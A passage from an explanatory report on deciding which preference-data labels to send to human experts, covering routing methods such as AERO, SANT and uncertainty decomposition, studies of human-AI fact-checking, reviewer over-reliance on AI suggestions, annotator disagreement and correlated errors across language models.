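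Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the model's possible answers and trains the model to choose among them. They show that training a model on all the data, estimating its confidence and the expert's separately, and then comparing the two can fail. In their example, there are two groups of items, the model can draw only a straight boundary, and the expert labels the larger group perfectly. A model trained on all the data has to fit both groups and fits neither, although it could have handled the smaller group well and left the larger one to the expert. This problem matters more when a model will label whatever the experts leave than when the cheap labels already exist, since in that case nobody is training their source.

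These methods require an estimate of how reliable experts are on each kind of item, which has to come from a sample labelled by more than one expert. If two experts each err on 10% of two-way choices, independently of each other, they will disagree on 18% of pairs. If they disagree on 42% of some type of pair, the implied error rate is 30%. If replacing a wrong label with a correct one is worth $20 and a review costs $5, a label of that type would be worth sending to an expert only if it had more than a 55% chance of being wrong.

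### Expected disagreement is not the value of a review

An expert may disagree with a recorded label because the label is wrong or because the expert has made a mistake, so the chance of disagreement is an unreliable basis for choosing which pairs to send. On a two-way choice with independent errors, that chance is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, where q is the chance that the recorded label is wrong and e is the chance that the expert is wrong. If the recorded label has a 40% chance of being wrong and the expert a 5% chance, they will disagree 41% of the time, and the review gains $7 before its cost. If the recorded label has a 10% chance of being wrong and the expert, working outside their specialty, has a 40% chance, they will disagree 42% of the time, and the review loses $6.

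Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, found another reason to distrust expected disagreement. A language model scored 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on ten aspects such as originality and clarity. For each paper, a rule then chose a few aspects for a human to judge, to help predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it. They showed that, under a linear model, the value of a human judgement is the square of how strongly it bears on the final score, multiplied by how much of its variation the AI scores cannot predict.

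This formula does not include the size of the gap between AI and human scores. If the AI rates every paper's clarity two points too high, its scores will constantly differ from human scores, but subtracting two points corrects the error without expert review.

With two human judgements per paper, choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement gave an average error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than following the formula. That difference is large because, for GPT-5-mini, human judgement could reduce the error by at most about 0.2 points, from about 0.70 with AI scores alone to 0.48 with all ten human judgements. Choosing aspects only by how strongly they affect the final score was often worse than choosing at random.

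The evidence has limits. The formula chose the same three aspects for every paper, so a fixed list did as well. The "human" judgements were extracted from existing reviews by a language model. The study allocated questions within each paper, not across papers, so applying it to preference pairs is an extrapolation. But its point about predictable bias should still apply to them. If an AI judge favours long answers by a steady amount, a developer can correct for that without paying experts to confirm it for each pair.

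The formula also never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it and the human scores therefore hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such aspects, whatever the formula selects. For preference data, the equivalent would be to send every pair on certain subjects to an expert.

### Routing during training

*AERO* makes the routing decision while a language model is training. Each round works as follows:

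1. The language model writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. A committee of 20 small networks scores the responses, and each network votes for its favourite. The prompt's score is the vote entropy over all 20 responses.
3. Otsu's method, which engineers developed to separate light from dark areas in images, divides the prompts into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group.
4. For each high-entropy prompt, the algorithm picks one response that a randomly chosen network likes best, and a second whose reward difference from the first is most disputed. The costly labeller, or oracle, compares them.
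5. For each low-entropy prompt, the algorithm picks the two responses that the committee can separate most confidently, and the committee supplies the label.
6. The language model trains on both kinds of label, but the committee trains only on the oracle's.

The last restriction prevents the committee from training on its own mistakes. The oracle labels everything for the first eight rounds, because disagreement among models with random starting weights is not informative.

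Otsu's method tries every possible cut and keeps the one that maximises

w₀ × w₁ × (u₀ − u₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts in the two groups and u₀ and u₁ are the groups' average scores. For scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, it cuts between 0.1 and 0.7. The formula contains neither the price of a label nor the chance of an error, and the paper itself calls the method "statistical rather than a decision-theoretic".

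A filter removes ambiguous pairs before labelling. It averages the entropy of each network's own prediction and drops the pair if the result exceeds 0.6, which typically means the networks put the probability between 29% and 71%. The average can also be high because the networks haven't learned enough. The filter dropped far more pairs just after the warm-up than later, when it settled at 5 to 10 per round. Some of the early drops were probably due to undertrained networks rather than ambiguous pairs, although the responses also changed as the language model trained.

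The results for Llama-3-8B come from a single run of each method. The win rates are length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Method | Oracle queries | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, which has the oracle label every pair | 38,400 | 40.47% |
| SEA, an earlier committee method that doesn't choose prompts by disagreement | 27,300 | 44.36% |
| *AERO* | 18,300 | 44.39% |

*AERO* matched SEA with a third fewer queries. On Arena-Hard, a different benchmark, the same models scored too closely to tell apart, and the original Llama model did about as well as any of them.

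The best evidence that disagreement itself helps comes from a control with a 1-billion-parameter model. Sending the oracle the same share of prompts, chosen at random, gave a lower average win rate at every budget, and disagreement routing did better overall in all three paired runs. The threshold mattered much less. In a single run, sending the oracle the 15% of prompts with the highest vote entropy gave a final win rate of 66.2% after 10,400 queries, while Otsu's method reached 63.8% to 64.6% after about 27,000. The difference in win rates may be chance, but most of the extra queries do not seem to have helped.

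The oracle in all these experiments is another reward model, not a person. It is consistent, and its answers count as correct by definition, so e is zero and no review can make a label worse. In a separate check, the oracle labelled 6,381 pairs that the algorithm had left to the committee, and it disagreed with the committee's labels on 23.6% of them. Low disagreement within the committee therefore identified prompts on which its labels were good enough to help training, but not reliably correct.

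The method needs more computing, mainly because it generates 20 responses per prompt instead of two. With the 1-billion-parameter model, it used about 31 more GPU-hours per run than online DPO but about 37,000 fewer queries. If experts had supplied the labels at $4 each, that would have saved almost $150,000, far more than the extra computing would cost.

### Choosing what to leave to the model

An earlier method, SANT, was designed around which items a model can safely label. In *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2024) pointed out that active learning picks items that will improve the model and leaves the model to label the rest, including items it will get wrong. SANT uses the items experts have already labelled to train a second network that predicts the model's mistakes. It multiplies the predicted chance of a mistake by an active-learning score and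 sends the items with the highest product to experts.

SANT was tested on judging whether film reviews are positive, completing a database of word relations and tagging scientific papers. Averaged over budgets from 10% to 90% of the data, the model's labels were 0.5, 4.9 and 4.5 percentage points more accurate, respectively, than under the best competing method. Nearly all the benefit came from predicting mistakes. On the word relations with a 50% budget, accuracy was 65.4% with the active-learning score alone, 71.6% with predicted mistakes alone and 71.8% with both.

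The gains almost disappear at small budgets. When experts labelled 10% of the items, as in the running example, SANT did no better than active learning on any of the tasks, and on the word relations it did slightly worse than sending the most uncertain items. The second network learns from examples of mistakes, and a small budget provides few. The experiments also used simulated experts who always answered correctly and charged the same price for every item. Under those conditions, the cost rule reduces to ranking items by the chance of an error, which the second network estimates.

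### Items that an expert cannot settle

If some pairs have no clear answer, a third option is to send them to nobody. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, built a router that can accept the cheap model's prediction, pay for a stronger source or abstain. For preference data, abstaining could mean dropping the pair. The router splits the model's expected loss into an irreducible part, which even the stronger source would incur, and a reducible part, which it would avoid. It then picks the cheapest action:

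| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Predict | Irreducible loss + reducible loss |
| Route | Irreducible loss + routing price |
| Abstain | Fixed penalty |

Routing is therefore better than predicting only when the reducible loss exceeds the routing price. The reducible loss corresponds to (q − e) × V in the cost rule.

The router separates reducible from irreducible loss by grouping items with similar predictions and comparing several human labels for each item. Suppose the model predicts 50% for every item in two groups. In the first group, people split evenly on each item. In the second, they agree on every item, but give half the items one label and half the other. The expected squared error is 0.25 in both groups, but it is all irreducible in the first and all reducible in the second. If the penalty is 0.1 for routing and 0.2 for abstaining, the router abstains on the first group and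 sends the second to the stronger source.

Routing items by reducible loss worked well on synthetic data. On three real datasets with many labels per item, it added little to ranking by total uncertainty once the model was calibrated, because most items with high reducible loss also had high irreducible loss. Much of the router's early advantage came from correcting poor calibration. A developer should therefore calibrate the model first, and collect several labels per item to estimate reducible loss only if ranking by total uncertainty still sends experts too many items they can't settle. The theory also assumes that the stronger label source is at least as good as the model on every item, and in the experiments that source was the full distribution of human answers, not one expert.

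In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) used models' explanations to help find contested items. They had five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano decide whether to remove online comments and explain why, prompting each copy to take a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They then measured how similar the explanations were and whether at least four of the five copies reached the same decision. They suspected that similar explanations with different decisions would indicate a conflict of values, which a person should resolve.

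Fewer than four copies agreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so a rule that escalated every such split would have sent three quarters of them to people. Taking the explanations into account predicted human disagreement better than vote entropy did:

| Signal | Correlation with human disagreement | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Decisions and explanations together | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
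| Classifier trained on 200 labelled comments | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

AUROC is the chance that the signal ranks a highly disputed comment above one that is not highly disputed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among the 127 comments with similar reasons but different decisions, the correlation was 0.52. The advantage depended on giving the five copies different perspectives. When all five had the same prompt, F1 fell to 0.50, slightly below the score of a rule that used only the similarity of the explanations.

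The target in this study was disagreement among human annotators, not wrong labels. When a comment splits annotators, a single expert's answer is often no more reliable than the label it would replace, so the cost rule would not send the comment for correction. The signal is more useful to a developer who wants several people's judgements on a contested item or needs to set the labelling policy.

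## What expert review adds, and items without one right answer

Under the cost rule, reviewers need to be more accurate than the existing labels only on the items they receive, not on the whole dataset. So far, the experts in the running example have always been right. If they instead err on 10% of pairs, they correct 405 of the 450 wrong labels among the 1,000 flagged pairs but spoil 55 of the 550 right ones. The net gain falls from 450 labels to 350, and it would be zero at an error rate of 45%.

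### A gain on fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini chatbot. Three trained fact-checkers had voted on whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers took the majority vote as the truth. The AI checker was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model trained to search the web, quote evidence and give a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. The human reviewers came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. They had passed a screen for general competence but were not experts in fact-checking. Each sentence had 5.5 human ratings on average.

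The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. When people decided the sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI decided the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant gain. The middle row of the table below can be derived from the other two.

| Sentences | Number | AI correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
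| Routed to people | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| AI verdict accepted | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People's accuracy was only 11 points lower on the routed sentences than on the others, while the AI's was 32 points lower. Having the same people decide the other 1,638 sentences would have replaced about 125 AI errors with about 290 human ones.

The method's main drawback is the errors it misses. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the sentences routed for review. Reviewing 15% of the items therefore gave an error recall of 47%, about three times better than chance. The other 125 or so errors were among the accepted sentences, an unflagged error rate of 7.6%, and in ordinary use nobody would have seen them. Even perfect reviewers would have raised total accuracy only to 93.5%.

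The actual reviewers got about 80 of the 280 routed sentences wrong, so they removed a net of only about 30 errors. This took roughly 1,500 ratings, or about two hours of work per error removed at their average pace.

In a further round, reviewers saw evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, which raised total accuracy to 91.3%. Both totals are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same data on which they measured the gain. Practice may also explain part of the second improvement, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, more practised reviewers with no help from the AI brought the total to 90.3%, with fewer ratings per sentence.

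### Almost no gain across nine datasets

In 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, including Jain, tried routing on a much wider range of problems in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets covering expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three people recruited through Prolific answered it too. The researchers left one dataset out of the routing tests because the AI scored 98.3% on it. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and tested the routing rules on the other 952.

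The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, the human majority on 49.9%, and the best routing rules on 69.3%, a gain of four questions over the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, so perfect routing could have added at most about nine points.

The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to those items, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the three deception datasets, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. A better signal could have helped on two of the three, where people and the AI tended to make different mistakes. In one of them, people noticed attempts at social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats.

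The study is too small to rule out a benefit from routing. If the true gain were 0.4 points, a repeat of the same size would detect it only 5.4% of the time, barely above the usual significance test's 5% false-alarm rate. The study also used only one AI model, and its reviewers had no special training, although some questions were written for people with doctorates.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. The dataset closest to Jain's task is FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that people can look up. Routing raised accuracy on it from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found. That gain was only three questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but those three make up most of the four-question gain.

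On most of the other datasets, reviewers were not good enough to help. Xu and colleagues had looked for tasks on which AI does much better than untrained people. Among the 122 test questions chosen for low AI confidence, the majority human answer was right 35.2% of the time and the AI's answer 37.7%. On Jain's routed sentences, by contrast, people did better than the AI by 11 points.

The number of possible answers matters too. When there are only two, as in judging whether a sentence is accurate, anyone who disagrees with a wrong verdict is right. When a question has ten options or needs a written answer, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. In the nine-dataset study, people were right on a little under 30% of the questions that the AI got wrong. Preference pairs, like Jain's task, have only two possible answers, but an untrained reviewer may find judging between two legal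 memos as hard as the questions Xu and colleagues used.

Better-qualified reviewers should help, though medical trials suggest that expertise alone isn't enough. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes randomised trials, including one published in 2026, in which physicians working with a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone. Those trials tested physicians and the model working on cases together and did not test sending doubtful cases to physicians. Before paying for a large review, a developer should have a few experts judge a sample of flagged items whose answers are known or settled by a panel, and check that the experts are more accurate than the existing labels.

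Better routing signals could also help. Both studies took the AI's confidence from a single model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the answers that one model gave most consistently. Other models disagreed more with the wrong answers in this group than with the right ones, so a second model can catch some errors that the first repeats every time. The difference faded on questions where the first model already looked uncertain. A follow-up to the nine-dataset study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), explores trained routers and probes that estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct.

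### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer who can see the recorded label tends to confirm it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers tag quotations from community discussions with themes from a fixed list, some with suggestions from a language model. The majority of workers chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had picked when they saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did, whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from an AI.

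GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. Workers spent 54 seconds on each item without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful may explain some of the difference. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of workers who had not seen its tags and 0.79 against the labels of those who had. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's tags in advance, the share of them that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%.

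A developer who shows experts the recorded labels could therefore find few errors and strong agreement between experts, and wrongly conclude that the cheap labels were good. Schroeder and colleagues used a task with several plausible answers and did not test experts, so the effect may be smaller for specialists checking facts.

Jain and colleagues compared ten ways of presenting a sentence, each with a separate group of reviewers. These are the results for individual reviewers on the 280 routed sentences:

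| What reviewers saw from the AI | All sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others in its row. Reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied on them. They did very well when the AI was right, but worse than unaided reviewers when it was wrong. Showing evidence without a conclusion was the only format that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made no difference. Neither did a debate format with one argument for each verdict, perhaps because it gave reviewers so much to read.

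Suppose the AI's verdicts are the recorded labels and reviewers relabel the 1,000 flagged pairs, performing at these rates. With no help, they correct about 277 wrong labels and change 158 right ones to wrong. When they see the AI's reasoning and verdict, they correct about 203 and introduce 77 errors. The net gains are similar, at 119 and 126, but reviewers who see the verdict miss many more of the existing errors. When they see only the evidence, they correct 288 and introduce 114 errors, for a net gain of 174.

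Jain and colleagues offered reviewers double pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's verdict still over-relied on it. Practice changed the results more than the extra pay did. Once reviewers had become better at the task, evidence no longer helped them, and those who saw the full output with a confidence score did worse than reviewers with no help. Experts may respond like these practiced reviewers from the start, so it is worth testing any form of assistance on the people who will use it.

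Evidence can also mislead when it comes with a recommendation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's advice included a supporting citation, the physicians were more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, up from 34%) but much less likely to resist wrong advice (35%, down from 92%). The result may differ from Jain's because Jain's reviewers saw quotations and had to draw their own conclusions, while the physicians saw a conclusion that the citation made more convincing.

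Asking experts to commit to an answer before they see an AI's doesn't fully protect them from being misled either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, so the results got slightly worse overall. The experts usually kept their first judgement, so over-reliance was much rarer than among the crowd workers.

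Showing reviewers two suggestions had a similar weakness in the nine-dataset study. Reviewers who saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised their accuracy on low-confidence questions from 28.4% to 38.3%. They gained 17.4 points when the AI's first choice was right, but only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. Xu and colleagues found that people fixated on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

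For a preference pair, the expert should see the prompt, the two responses in random order and any sources needed to check them. The screen should hide the recorded label, the models' prediction and the score that flagged the pair. Experts who know that every pair in the queue is suspect may also start looking for reasons to overturn labels. Mixing in some unflagged pairs would counter this, and the experts' judgements on those pairs would also be useful for an audit.

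### Why people prefer different answers

Hiding the label helps only if there is a right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of these disputed pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair can belong to more than one category.

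| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: what the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
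| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the categories. Still, only the last row describes a problem that an expert can settle by checking facts. Most of the others depend on what the user wants, and legal or medical expertise doesn't help decide whether a 53-word response about necklaces is better than a 356-word one.

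Experts can also disagree within their own field. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, they scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicide, and least about responses on attention-deficit disorder.

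The lowest figure was for how clearly a response conveyed the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 because they did not say explicitly that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4. In interviews, one of the three psychiatrists put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and the third looked for attention to culture and context.

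Jafari and colleagues conclude that more calibration would not solve the problem, because it would require experts to give up defensible clinical views. That seems right for some of the disagreements, but their measure may understate how much experts agree on preference data. The intraclass correlation they used counts a constant difference in strictness between raters as disagreement. In a preference pair, the same rater judges both responses, so that difference cancels out. For example, two psychiatrists could differ by a full point on every response and still prefer the same response in every pair.

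Direct evidence on pairs is nevertheless not much more reassuring, given how often the physicians in *ClinAlign* and the experts in MultiPref disagreed.

### Can models recognise an ambiguous item?

Ordinary reward models can't pick out the ambiguous pairs that experts have no way to settle. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small difference in reward scores identified pairs on which people strongly disagreed. Across several models and two datasets, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing (0.5).

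An AI judge is no better at identifying pairs that people disagree on. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of those pairs and 73.1% of the pairs people agreed on.

Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict a range of opinions. One version outputs a mean score and a spread for each response, and is trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. A pair looks disputed if the means are close and the spreads are wide. This version reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another, which predicts how many people would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These results are better than chance but too weak to justify discarding pairs automatically.

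In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) tested whether a committee of five image models that identify emotions in photographs of faces can separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Ten people had labelled each photograph, so the researchers could compare the committee's measures of ambiguity and unfamiliarity with disagreement among the labellers.

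The members' average uncertainty, which should track ambiguity, had a correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement. Mutual information had a correlation of 0.59, although in theory it should not reflect ambiguity at all. It was also only moderately good at detecting unfamiliar images, with an average AUROC of 0.70 for the most heavily distorted photographs.

The separation was imperfect but still useful for routing. The researchers rejected images with high mutual information and kept the rest, marking those with high average uncertainty as ambiguous. When both rules rejected the same share of distorted images, this one kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as a rule based on a single score. But a single model trained on the full set of human votes predicted disagreement as well as the committee did, with a correlation of 0.67. A developer who only wants to find ambiguous items may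 therefore gain more from collecting several labels for some items than from training a committee.

There is similar evidence from language models. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that common uncertainty scores did not distinguish ambiguous questions from gaps in a model's knowledge, even when the scores were combined. Adding a classifier trained to recognise ambiguity made it easier to predict when the model would be wrong. The classifier worked best on a dataset with careful human labels for ambiguity, which preference datasets rarely have.

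### What to do with disputed pairs

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the item, the task or the annotators, and separates systematic differences from random ones. These distinctions help in choosing among four responses to disagreement, because each response suits a different cause and has a different drawback.

Getting several reviews of each pair works well when experts disagree because of random mistakes. If each expert is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. Extra reviews help less when experts truly disagree. If 60% of qualified experts would prefer response A, one expert picks A 60% of the time, a majority of three 65%, and a majority of five 68%. Tripling the number of reviews makes the result only slightly more repeatable, and the majority label doesn't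 show that 40% of experts would choose differently. Three reviews per pair would also cut the number of pairs reviewed in the running example from 1,000 to 333.

**A label distribution** records how the experts split. If three of five prefer A, the developer can train the reward model towards a 60% probability, or a reward lead of about 0.4, instead of pushing A's lead ever higher. But five votes are a rough measure, since a pair that divides experts evenly overall will split a panel of five by 4 to 1 or wider 37.5% of the time. The distribution also loses the reasons behind the votes, and averaging the psychiatrists' ratings gives a standard that none of them holds. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before rating, so that developers can keep the ratings from each approach separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach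 fits its users, but the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know who its next user will be.

**Clearer instructions** are the cheapest way to resolve disputes about length, format and refusals. A rule such as "prefer the shorter answer if both are complete" can settle thousands of pairs, and an AI judge can often apply it without an expert. Another rule could settle whether a response about mental health must state that it comes from an AI. Labels made under the old instructions would need rechecking. Such rules also replace annotators' preferences with the developer's, so annotators who later agree may be following the policy without sharing those preferences. Instructions also can't supply missing facts about the user, which the psychiatrists said they often needed to judge a response.

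**Exclusion** avoids training on an arbitrary winner, but dropping every disputed pair would remove 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref. In mental health, losses would be greatest among examples about psychosis and suicide, where a model most needs guidance. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious model behaviour or human oversight after release.

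Excluding disputed items makes more sense for test sets, where they can penalise reasonable behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public test scored by an AI judge. In six cases, a model being tested responded to an unclear prompt by asking the user what they meant, and the judge marked it down in five of them.

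## Wrong labels on which the models agree

Disputed pairs are at least easy to notice, because people or models give different answers. Measures of disagreement use only the models' predictions, so they miss confident errors, which are wrong labels that every model supports. The number of these errors depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

### Five models that are each wrong on 20% of pairs

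Suppose five models each pick the wrong response in 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of pairs. Now suppose all five models are wrong on the same 10% of pairs. For its error rate to stay at 20%, each model must also be wrong on 11.1% of the remaining pairs. If those errors are independent, all five are wrong on 10.0% of pairs in total, about 300 times as many as before.

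| | Independent errors | 10% of pairs fool every model |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Two given models disagree | 32% | 18% |
| The majority is wrong | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| All five agree | 33% | 60% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| Share of unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 17% |

Suppose the developer labels 10,000 pairs by majority vote, and experts review every pair on which at least one model dissents. If the models' errors were independent, the experts would find 576 of 579 wrong labels. With the shared errors, they would find about 104 of 1,104, although each model is equally accurate in both cases.

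The shared errors also make the models seem more accurate than they are. If two models disagreed on 18% of pairs and their errors were independent, each would be wrong about 10% of the time. A developer who assumed independence would estimate an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%, and could not detect the mistake without some correct labels.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match 33% of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time.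 On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

More accurate models had more mistakes in common. When both were wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same answer about 13.5 percentage points more often on Helm and 5 points more often on Hugging Face. Being from the same company added only 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, so choosing models from different companies removes little of the overlap. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

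Some of the rise with accuracy may come from the questions themselves. A strong model gets few easy questions wrong, so its errors are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error.

These percentages don't carry over directly to preference pairs. A pair has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always match, and the useful question is how often they are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that also works with two options:

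similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models give the same answer if each draws one according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. With two options and accuracies a and b, it is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.68 for two of the five models above. When their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and the similarity is 0. When 10% of pairs cause every model to err, they agree on 82% and the similarity is 0.44. A developer needs some correct labels to calculate the similarity, because chance agreement depends on accuracy.

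Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model had been right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

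Shared errors explain much of this bias. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer if it would have got the question wrong. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones. An AI judge that labels responses from a stronger model could likewise mark down the better response, and a committee of similar models would then support the wrong label.

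Newer models still make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions without web access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models' errors had been independent, a vote among 15 models of this accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

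The 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested averaged 74.6%. A majority vote scored almost ten points higher and lost only to the best four models, so their conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Their results are even more encouraging for finding doubtful labels. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so they agreed on at most 100 answers, of which at most 5 were wrong. But they split on the other 205 questions, so an expert would have had to review two thirds of the test. The strongest models alone would split less often, but they would probably also all be wrong together more often.

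### Where shared mistakes come from

The five questions that every model got wrong had different problems. Two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, and models tend to choose a concrete answer instead. One asked about a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested legal doctrine. An expert could easily correct the first two, would need the document for the third, and might not be able to settle the others.

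Models can also agree on a wrong label because of gaps in their training data. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier can learn to use colour alone and then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Five classifiers trained on the same pictures would probably all make this mistake. Similarly, all the reward models in a committee can learn a consistent bias in their training labels, such as a preference for longer responses.

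Other shared errors are harder to explain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on 529 questions whose answers are numbers that people can only estimate. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this bias explained only about 17% of the error that each model repeated on a question. After the researchers removed the bias, the errors of different models still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause either, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average error across models by only 5.3%. Much of the remaining error could come from similar training text or from the way people wrote the questions.

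### What separate pretraining changes

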